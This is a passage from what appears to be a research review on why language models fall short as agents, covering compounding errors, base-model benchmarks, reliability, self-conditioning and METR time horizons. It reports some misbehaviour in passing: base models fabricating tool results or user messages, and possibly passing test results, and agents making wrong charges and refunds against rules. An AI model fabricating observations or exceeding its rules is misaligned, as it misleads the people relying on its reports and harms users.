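Delusion and incoherence can affect even a perfect predictor. Real models also make mistakes, and a mistake can put an agent in a situation that no expert in its training data reached. For instance, a self-driving car that drifts slightly towards the verge may have no training examples of how to drive well from there.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the classic bound on this problem, which Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. Suppose that a task has H steps worth one point each, and that an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. In the worst case it never recovers from its first mistake. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and costs all the points from there on, so the expected loss is

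Σₜ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ (H − t + 1) ≤ min{H, εH²}

The loss can grow with the square of the task's length because a longer task gives the imitator more chances to make a mistake and more points to lose after one. With an error rate of 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.055 points over 10 steps and 4.9 points over 100 steps, or 89 times as much. An imitator that recovered at once from every mistake would lose only 0.1 points over 100 steps.

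Many agent tasks are scored once, as pass or fail, instead of at each step, and the growth with the number of steps is then less steep. An agent that never recovers from an error fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. This is 9.5% for the 100-step task, and at first it rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

Rajaraman and colleagues asked whether a cleverer method could avoid the square when every step earns a reward. In the worst case, none can. For any method that learns from N demonstrations in a world with |S| states, there is a task on which it loses at least

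min{H, |S|H²/N}

up to a constant factor. Their proof uses a world in which some states are too rare for the demonstrations to cover. The learner has to guess there, and a wrong action sends it to a dead end for the rest of the task. Being able to consult the expert during practice doesn't help, because the expert's advice is useless once the learner is in the dead end. Plain imitation achieves a loss of the same order when the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, so in this setting it is about as good as any method can be. More demonstrations do help. Ten times as many cut the loss about tenfold, but if the task becomes twice as long, the learner needs four times as many to keep the loss the same.

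This worst case assumes that nothing the learner finds out about one state or step applies to another. A language model is different, since it uses the same weights at every step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the dependence on length then disappears if the learner trains with log loss, the next-token loss that language models use. For an expert π* that always makes the same choice in the same situation, the imitator π̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

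J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here J is the expected total reward, R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The formula doesn't include the number of steps.

The imitator and the expert are in the same situations until they first disagree, so the expert's records are enough to estimate how often a candidate policy would depart from the expert at some point in an episode. If a candidate would do so in 5% of episodes, about ten of 200 demonstrations should contain an action it would not have taken, whether each demonstration has 10 steps or 10,000. Training would almost certainly reject that candidate.

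The result requires three conditions. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy. It must share its weights across steps, so that the set of candidate policies doesn't grow with the length of the task. The total reward must have a fixed limit, as it does when the only reward is a pass at the end. The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss grows with H in the worst case when the first two conditions hold.

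| | Expert always makes the same choice | Expert's choices vary |
|---|---|---|
| One pass-or-fail reward | No growth | No growth |
| A reward at every step | In proportion to H | In proportion to H² |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for ordinary text, because people's writing varies a good deal. In that case, even with a pass-or-fail reward, halving the loss can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

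Foster and colleagues apply this to language models by treating the prompt as the starting situation and each token as an action. If a correct answer earns a single reward, the answer's length does no harm by itself. They therefore expect errors that build up in practice to come from the data, the architecture or the optimisation, not from a basic limit of next-token prediction.

Foster and colleagues' experiments support this only in part. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the gap between the imitator and the expert stayed about the same, or shrank, as episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps. But the gap grew with length in the one language-like test, where small transformers had to close strings of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues explain that longer strings require a more complex expert, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did rise. Their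 explanation seems reasonable, but long agent tasks are probably more like the brackets than the walking. The last hour of a software project may depend on everything before it, whereas a walking figure repeats the same few movements.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied learners that can't represent the expert exactly. They measured the distance between two models by comparing the probabilities each gives to whole sequences. They found cases where the best available model is within a squared distance ε² of the expert, but next-token training picks one whose squared distance is on the order of ε²H, where H is the sequence length. In these cases, the chosen model's output gets worse with length even though a good model was available.

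Changing the loss doesn't solve this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that adds up separate losses for each token can have its error multiplied by a factor proportional to H. Another method avoids this growth in principle but takes too much computation to use in practice. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth for a simplified class of language models. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how closely real training resembles them. But the condition in Foster and colleagues' result is unlikely to hold exactly for a language model, since a finite network can't represent the whole distribution of internet text.

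### What more text could cure

More text should help most with compounding errors. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, enough demonstrations make the imitator as good as the expert, and the loss shrinks with more data even in Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case. More text wouldn't help if the model is too small to represent the expert, though a larger model might.

More text of the same kind wouldn't cure delusion. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence of actions and observations. The result about log loss doesn't protect against it either, because that result assumes that the learner sees everything the expert's choices depended on. The trading model buys and sells in exactly the same proportions as the expert, so it is a perfect copy if we compare only the visible records. The model needs text that shows what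 the expert knew. Test output missing from a pull request is therefore a more serious problem than a shortage of examples.

Whether more training data reduces incoherence depends on who wrote it. With a million more games by random players, the model in the card game would still open with a diamond a third of the time. If one player in ten were an expert who always played three diamonds, that share would rise to 49%, and if half were experts, to 82%. A prompt that picks out the experts could have the same effect, as the "Professor Smith" prompt partly did for truthful answers. Neither approach works if nobody in the corpus does the task well.

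However, filtering a corpus for expertise might make delusions worse while reducing incoherence, unless the text also shows what the experts saw. For example, if the traders in the data were right only 60% of the time, the model would predict that 60% of its own random trades make a profit, which isn't far from the true 50%. If the traders were always right, it would predict that all of its trades make a profit.

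Neither Ortega and colleagues nor Douglas and colleagues tested their mechanism on a full-scale language model. Delusion would lead a model to invent authors, but a model could also invent them for other reasons. The effects may well be weaker in practice, since agents receive many informative observations and a model can learn from the format of a conversation which words are its own. Researchers could still test the theory's prediction that both failures are worst in base models and fade as a model trains on the results of its own actions.

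## How weak are pretrained models as agents?

The most direct way to measure a base model as an agent is to put it in a harness and give it a task. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) tested six recent base models this way on SWE-bench Verified. Five solved no tasks, and the sixth, Qwen-3.5-35B, solved 20.2%. The finished versions of these six models solve between 38.8% and 80.6%.

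A score of zero is hard to interpret because the model may be unable to write a tool call that the harness accepts, lack the programming skill, or not persist with the task for long enough. Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness can't distinguish these causes if no tool call ever works, because even a model that fully used its abilities would then do no better than random actions, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

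### Writing the transcript instead of acting in it

Yu and colleagues describe the format failures they had to work around to run another test. They gave base models an agent's transcript that ended with a label announcing the next tool call. One model continued with prose instead of a tool call 47.9% of the time, and in 56% of those cases it made up a tool result or a user message. This is reasonable behavior for a predictor, since transcripts contain observations as well as actions. But if a harness let such text through, the model could invent a passing test result and then treat it as evidence, an extreme form of the delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

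The researchers then added a line stating that the investigation was complete and asking for one edit to the code. Most of the outputs that still failed repeated this line. Writing the opening characters of the tool call for the model helped more, since the model then had to continue from inside an action. In a small trial, this raised the share of usable actions from 27% to 50%, and the share that edited the code from 10% to 27%. Letting the model write a short plan first made the results worse, apparently because the plan gave it more transcript to continue.

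With these aids in place, Yu and colleagues tested whether base models could finish work that a stronger agent had begun. They replayed successful trajectories and ran each task's tests after changes to the code to find the "decisive step" at which the tests first passed. The base model took over just before that step and had up to three steps to fix the problem.

| Model | Base model alone, one attempt | Base model from the decisive step, best of 32 attempts | Finished model alone, one attempt |
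|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 79.6% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron Ultra | 0% | 83.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 20.2% | 63.3% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron Super | 0% | 58.2% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron Nano | 0% | 35.7% | 38.8% |

The middle column uses a much easier test than the others. It counts a task as solved if any of 32 attempts works, and it covers only 98 starting points, all from tasks that a strong agent had solved. Still, a model that solved nothing alone could often write a working fix once another agent had found the fault. On DeepSWE, a harder benchmark of long programming tasks, ten base models scored between 2.5% and 45.8% on the same test, so many of them also lacked the skill to finish difficult work.

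Besides the format, the replayed trajectory shows where the fault is and may already contain part of the fix. The added line is an instruction to stop investigating. With a more neutral prompt, base models tended to keep exploring, or to write a script that reproduced the bug instead of fixing it. This could be a lack of direction, or it could be good prediction, since agents spend many of their steps exploring.

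Yu and colleagues suspect that Qwen-3.5-35B did better alone because it was familiar with the format of agent trajectories, not because it was better at programming. This is plausible, since some base models have now been trained on many trajectories. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), for example, describes a model with 2 billion parameters whose pretraining data included 200 billion tokens of agent trajectories. We therefore can't infer from the 20.2% what a model learns from ordinary text.

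### Agent work as exam questions

Another approach is to test base models without the harness. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) converts agent tasks and successful trajectories into 5,982 questions that a base model can answer by choosing a letter or completing a line. Most prompts begin with three solved examples to show the expected format.

In one type of question, the model gets the first part of a bug-fixing trajectory and has to choose what the agent should plan to do next. The right answer is what the agent actually planned, and the wrong answers are its plans from later steps. In one question, the right answer is to run the reproduction script again, and a wrong one is to check whether the changes affect other tests. Another type asks for the exact next command. Others ask which of four passages contains a bug, or which patch fixes it. The wrong patches are ones that failed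 when the researchers ran them. For questions about installing software, the wrong options are copies of the correct plan with steps removed, added or reordered. The remaining 2,255 questions are about web research, such as choosing the next search or the best of several reports.

The number of options varies by task, and Qin and colleagues don't give an overall chance level. Random guessing would score 25% on finding bugs, about 17% on choosing the next research step, about 14% on choosing an outline for a report, and almost 0% on writing an exact command. The table shows results for some of the 14 base models.

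| Base model | Find the bug | Choose the patch | Plan the next step of a fix | Write the next command of a fix | Software average | Research average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 23.7% | 29.3% | 32.5% | 22.4% | 24.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.0% | 25.9% | 42.0% | 22.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.3% | 32.3% | 53.5% | 29.5% | 41.6% | 45.6% |
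| Llama 4 Scout | 25.1% | 24.1% | 50.6% | 28.6% | 34.9% | 43.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 29.0% | 32.3% | 39.9% | 27.0% | 41.9% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 26.5% | 37.1% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 40.3% | 58.6% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 33.6% | 34.9% | 60.9% | 28.2% | 49.9% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% | 28.6% | 50.0% | 66.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 33.6% | 66.0% | 52.3% | 30.3% | 52.6% | 53.1% |

Even the best models were only a little better than chance at finding the bug. But the wrong passages overlap with the right one, so these questions may mostly test whether a model can identify exactly where the right one starts and ends. The better models stood out much more when choosing a patch or planning the next step.

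GLM-4.5 almost certainly scored zero for writing commands because of another format failure. The smaller GLM-4.5-Air got 27% of the same questions right, and GLM-4.5 itself becomes a capable agent after post-training. Removing the harness reduced the format problem but didn't eliminate it.

### Does the training data explain the gaps?

Qin and colleagues built their benchmark because ordinary tests of base models are poor predictors of how well the models work as agents. Six base models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but after post-training their scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by about 30 points. Each developer used its own post-training, which could have caused the gap. Yu and colleagues instead gave three base models identical SFT on 16.8 billion tokens. The models then scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified, so the choice of base model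 also affects agent performance.

Qin and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to training data. They point out that Qwen3-4B scored 38.8% on the software questions and SmolLM3-3B only 24.3%, although the two have similar sizes and designs. GLM-4.5-Air likewise scored 41.9% against 34.9% for Llama 4 Scout. They infer that the stronger models' developers optimised the pretraining data for agent work.

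This explanation may be right, but the researchers didn't vary the training data themselves. They compared models from different companies, which could also differ in how much text they saw or how well they handle long documents. The scores also don't fit the explanation especially well. About three-quarters of Qwen3-4B's lead over SmolLM3-3B comes from two types of question about installing software, and the two models are practically equal at writing the next command of a bug fix. GLM-4.5-Air does worse than Llama 4 Scout on both types of question made from bug-fixing trajectories, where training on trajectories should help most. Those questions have very long prompts, which Qin and colleagues think some models handle poorly.

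Many of the questions are also faulty. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the software questions using an automated reviewer that could run code. They judged 43.2% invalid because the marked answer was wrong or wasn't the only right one. In one question, two options had identical text but only one counted as correct. Questions about how to fix an installation error were the worst type, with 90.5% invalid, and are one of the two types behind Qwen3-4B's lead. A model could often find the marked answer to these questions by picking the most coherent plan, without being able to predict whether it would fix the error.

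Better evidence for the role of data comes from experiments that change the data but not the model, such as Singhal and colleagues' comparison of mid-training with and without agent records.

### Predicting the finished agent

APTBench can rank models well despite its flaws. Yu and colleagues gave it to ten base models and compared the scores with the finished models' results on SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was 0.88 for APTBench's software questions and 0.90 for its research questions. For HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, it was −0.39. The questions about web research predicted programming ability as well as the software questions did, so the benchmark may be measuring something general, such as a model's overall strength or its ability to follow a long record, more than the separate skills it is meant to test.

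Yu and colleagues' own measures did about as well. The takeover test had a correlation of 0.95 when they used DeepSWE trajectories. A cheaper measure, which reached 0.96, doesn't require the model to write anything. It calculates how probable the model finds the strong agent's decisive action, in bits per byte:

BPB = −(1/|B|) Σⱼ log₂ p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

The sum covers the tokens of the action, and |B| is the action's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes makes the scores comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. On one set of trajectories, Nemotron Nano averaged 0.149 bits per byte and Qwen-3.5-35B averaged 0.092. At those rates, Qwen would assign a particular 500-byte action about 380 million times the probability that Nano would. Qwen's probability for that exact text would still be 2⁻⁴⁶, partly because many other edits would also work.

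IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a similar method, which uses likelihood on held-out trajectories and tests of individual abilities to track a model's progress through pretraining and mid-training. Its description of these measures does not report a correlation with later agent results.

Singhal and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, had less success using such measures to design their mid-training. They tried the likelihood of decisive actions, the likelihood of code from unseen repositories, the code-completion test RepoBench, and LoCoDiff, in which a model reconstructs a file from its history of changes. All four scores improved with mid-training, but they didn't track the results after SFT closely enough to guide choices between recipes.

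The two NVIDIA findings are compatible. The ten finished models in the first study had scores up to 42 points apart, while versions of a single model often differ by only a few points, one or two of which may be noise. A measure that can rank finished models may therefore be useless for comparing versions of one model. Developers can also raise some scores by training on similar material. After 10 billion tokens of mid-training on data that was half code changes, a model reconstructed 29.8% of LoCoDiff's files exactly, compared with 1.3% without that data. A model trained on the full mixture reached only 26.8% after 500 billion tokens. A developer who trusted this score would add more code changes, although agent records improved the finished agent more.

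Singhal and colleagues didn't test APTBench, and Yu and colleagues tested it only across different models. It may therefore be useful for choosing a base model. Qin and colleagues hoped it could guide the choice of training data, but neither study shows that it can. All these measures test what the model would do after a good agent's steps, so they can't detect errors that build up when the model continues from its own steps.

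### Bringing out latent ability

If a base model already has most of what an agent needs, a few examples should be enough to make it act as one. ReAct, a 2022 prompting method, gave early support for this. It put worked examples that alternated written reasoning with actions in a base model's prompt, and the model continued the pattern on a new task. This qualifies Ruthenis's claim that no prompt had ever made a model act as an agent, although the tasks were short. The examples also showed the model a strategy as well as a format, so the results don't show which of the two it lacked.

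A more recent result seems stronger. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on only 78 trajectories, which GPT-5 and four doctoral students produced together. The model's average score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long programming and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 examples from another dataset raised the score only to 47.8%, and 260 examples from a third dataset lowered it to 29.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that agency comes from careful selection of demonstrations, not from large amounts of data.

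But GLM-4.5 was already an agent. Xiao and colleagues apparently started from the finished model, which *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. Its developers had also included agent-oriented data before post-training, according to Qin and colleagues. The experiment therefore can't show that ordinary text gives a model latent agency, just as s1 couldn't because it started from an instruction-tuned model.

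It does suggest that a few well-chosen examples can greatly change how an existing agent works, though this may be partly an effect of the test. The 78 trajectories came from the same harness that the researchers used for AgencyBench. They illustrate their method with a request to build the board game Gomoku in stages, ending with a computer opponent, and one of the ten test tasks is to build the same game in much the same way. If that request was among the 78, the model had practised for part of the test. On the seven other benchmarks they report, fine-tuning raised the model's average score from 42.1% to 45.6% when it had the harness's tools, a much smaller gain than on AgencyBench.

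### Format, skill or persistence

Missing format is the best-established weakness, since adding a few characters at the start of a tool call nearly doubled the share of usable actions. After Yu and colleagues gave three base models identical SFT, the models' final scores still ranged from 28.5% to 61.2%. The scores should have been about the same if the models had only needed to learn to use the tools. The models finished in the same order as in a takeover test before fine-tuning, where they had scored 13.1%, 34.6% and 46.9%. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but they seem to have already differed in programming skill, with the weaker ones lacking a good deal of it.

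None of these tests isolates persistence. APTBench tests one step or one answer at a time, and the takeover test stops after three steps. Running a base model alone would test persistence, but the model usually fails on the format first. Qwen-3.5-35B's 20.2% shows that a base model can sometimes complete a whole task, though it may have learned this from trajectories. To separate the causes, researchers could force every output to be a valid tool call and let the model run for as long as a finished agent does. If it then abandoned bugs that it could fix when started at the decisive step, the problem would be persistence.

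## Where do fully trained agents still fall short?

Fully trained models, unlike base models, rarely get the output format wrong, so researchers can test directly whether a model uses its abilities, and whether it still does so on a repeat run or after a hundred steps. The results go out of date quickly, and most of the careful studies cover models from 2025 and the first half of 2026.

### Using the abilities they have

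Everitt and colleagues measured goal-directedness in eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They used four tasks, one of which is to build the tallest two-block tower. In another, the model is told the heights of up to five blocks and must divide them into two towers of nearly equal height, which takes thought but no measuring. In a third, the model must also build those towers, while the environment replaces about one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserts a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of this, so the model must also measure the blocks. On each task, the researchers judged each model against its results on separate tests of the necessary skills.

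Several models reached full goal-directedness on the task that required only thought. None clearly did so on the two tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the test couldn't rule it out. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but started building instead. Three of its readings were within 0.7 cm of each other, which is less than the typical error of about 1 cm for a single reading of a block that size. Averaging nine readings would have cut the error to about a third of a centimetre.

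The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same sub-tasks one at a time in a single conversation than when they managed the whole task themselves, so the longer prompt wasn't the main cause of the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its measured skills allowed.

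Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which would work against careful measuring. Another possible cause is that ordinary text seldom shows the checking behind a piece of work, as with the pull request. Both explanations are untested, because the study compared finished models and didn't vary their training. Its results also come from an older kind of model. The researchers tried some "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, but these invented the environment's replies so often that systematic testing was difficult.

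*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on a simpler task: walking to a marked square on a grid that the model can see in full. The model's moves were less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly affect accuracy. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

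The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. In text about games, a key nearly always opens something, so the model might have learned to go for keys during pretraining, though the researchers didn't test this.

The study also used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. A wrong step that seems to show a lack of goal-directedness may therefore be a well-aimed attempt to reach the goal, if the model's internal map has the goal in the wrong place. So far the evidence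 comes from one fairly small model on an easy kind of grid. The researchers report that even frontier models backtrack needlessly when they can see only part of the grid.

### Succeeding on every run

Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, but the overall reliability score rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. From GAIA, they used the 165 validation questions, which require web browsing and working with files. From τ-bench, they used only the 26 of 50 airline tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors. Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the data formats.

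| Dimension | Where models did well or improved | What remained weak |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Models chose similar kinds of action on each run | Outcomes, the order of actions and the amount of computation varied between runs |
| Robustness | Most models coped with tool failures and changed formats | Rewording the instructions still hurt several models, especially on GAIA |
| Predictability | Average confidence moved closer to the actual success rate, most of all in Claude models | On GAIA, confidence became no better at separating successes from failures |
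| Bounded harm | Recent models broke fewer rules | Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation |

The inconsistency is surprising because, where possible, the researchers set the models to always choose the most probable token. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding differences that depend on server load. A difference this small can change one token, and in an agent loop everything after that token may change too. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways.

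The gap between accuracy and reliability may be partly due to how reliability is scored. When a model's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0, but its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from 0.001% to 3%. A model can therefore become more likely to succeed repeatedly even if its reliability score stays flat.

The weakness in predictability is harder to dismiss. On τ-bench, all the models were severely overconfident, with modest improvement only in newer Claude models. For most models, discarding the lowest-confidence attempts raised accuracy no more than discarding attempts at random, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

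Rabanser and colleagues think progress may be uneven because of what developers train for. Calibration and rule-following have improved noticeably, which suggests that developers trained for them deliberately, while consistency has improved little. The researchers can't confirm this because developers keep their training methods private, and consistency may instead be harder to train. Rewarding consistency directly would be one way to test whether it is harder to train or has just been neglected.

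*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined which parts of an agent's behaviour vary between runs of the same task. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each did 19 office tasks ten times (1,140 runs in total). The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. The sequence of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 across runs of the same task, where 1 means identical. The arguments (the search terms, dates and other details the model gave the tools) averaged only 0.69.

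Yagubyan also found that the combinations of model and task with the most stable tool sequences succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the others. Unstable sequences may not cause the failures, since a hard or vague task could lead to both. Variation in the arguments was not significantly related to success, and much of it was harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. Even the tasks labelled hard took an average of only three tool calls, which may be why the order of actions looks more stable here than in Rabanser and colleagues' results.

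Yagubyan's explanation is that training examples include many tasks of the same type that use the same tools but different names, dates and search terms. Training would then give a clearer signal about which tools to use than about how to fill in the details. The study does not test this explanation directly. Doing so would require training models on different sets of examples.

### Errors over many steps

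As with compounding errors in imitation, an agent that gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99.9% per step, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time, but at 99% only 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the longest task that an agent can complete with a chosen probability s:

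H = ln s / ln p

The task length H at which an agent has a 50% chance of success is 69 steps if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and 693 steps if it does so 99.9% of the time. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which might look trivial on a test of single steps, makes H ten times as long.

This model assumes that p stays constant, so Sinha and colleagues tested whether it does. Their prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. On each turn the language model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. This requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn, even without thinking. Yet the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the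 task went on.

As a run continues, the prompt gets longer and fills with the model's own mistakes, and either could lower accuracy. To separate the two effects, one study replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no wrong answers, larger models did better, and models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. Scale therefore largely solved the problem of long prompts, at least up to 100 turns. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in the largest models.

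Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It fits Andreas's account of how models infer authors from text. A history full of wrong totals is evidence that the writer is bad at addition, so a model that predicts text well would predict more wrong totals.

Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for success instead of continuing the pattern, or the models may ignore their old answers, since their reasoning didn't refer back to them. Hiding earlier turns from models without thinking also reduced the effect, which supports the second explanation.

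The Qwen3 models showed self-conditioning when thinking was off, apparently with the same weights, so reinforcement learning can't have removed it from the weights entirely. Prompting other models to reason step by step didn't remove it either. If thinking works by letting a model ignore its past answers, it may help less in real work, where an agent that has edited 40 files has to account for those edits.

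Thinking also let models do many more steps in one turn. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, this would mean about one error in 9,800 additions. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't add up more than six numbers.

Self-conditioning may occur because models get too little practice at continuing well after their own mistakes. Demonstrations tend to come from successful runs, so they seldom show an agent recovering from earlier errors. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because it changed only the prompts, not the training.

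### Failures in clusters

The simple model also assumes that failures are independent. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for cases resembling self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating an early mistake until the run collapsed. They estimated that these made up about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (text-based household tasks). The estimates are rough, and an agent might also repeat a mistake because it can't find another approach.

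Failures also cluster by task. The pass@10 and pass^10 that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured mean that their computer-use agent solved roughly 36% of the tasks in all ten attempts, 42% in some and 22% in none. If it had had the same success rate on every task, a pass@10 of 78% would mean a success rate of 14% per attempt and a pass^10 of practically zero. Training for reliability can help most with the tasks the agent solved only sometimes, because it has shown that it can do them. The tasks it never solved probably require new abilities, or at least a different approach.

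### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. It estimates how a model's success rate changes with task length, then reports the length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reports that these time horizons for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. METR's February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

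*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The one-week figure is presumably the 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure. Faisal also reports that the length of task the best models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

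The two horizons are further apart than the simple model predicts. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of a fatal mistake, the 50% horizon would be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or 3.1, times the 80% horizon, whatever the size of the risk. It was 5.5 times as long for GPT-5 and about 14 times as long for Opus 4.6. These agents succeed on some very long tasks but fail a fair number of much shorter ones. This would happen if success depends heavily on the kind of task as well as its length, so it is further evidence that failures cluster.

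The exact ratios are uncertain because the horizon estimates are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the benchmark has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long these tasks take people. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that its expanded set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do.

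Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. GPT-5's 80% horizon is in this range, so a small difference in ability could have changed it a lot.

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

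METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects these results to training. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Models may therefore fall short on judgement because training lacks a usable reward for it. The two tasks don't establish this, since models could be bad at them for other reasons.

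Even where a program can check the result, the reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and finds this problem in both training and evaluation. It also notes that a better harness often lets the same model finish longer tasks, so training isn't responsible for every shortfall.

Under the simple model, an agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 500-step task only 0.7% of the time. With 16 attempts per task, as in the version of GRPO that Zhang and colleagues used, all 16 would fail about 90% of the time. Training on the outcome reward would then have no above-average attempt to reinforce, even though the agent had done almost every step correctly.

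## Does training on records of agents at work close the gap?

A model that fails every attempt at a task can still learn from a record of another agent completing it, because the record provides an action to imitate at every step. Ordinary text contains few such records, so developers now create them, either by rewriting documents as records of imagined agents at work or by running real agents, and add billions of tokens of these records to mid-training.

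### Agent work written from documents

Running a research agent is slow, and every web search costs money. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, avoided both problems by having language models write most of the training data without using any tools. They used this data to build AgentFounder, an agent that answers hard questions by searching the web. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 300 billion tokens of the data, then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

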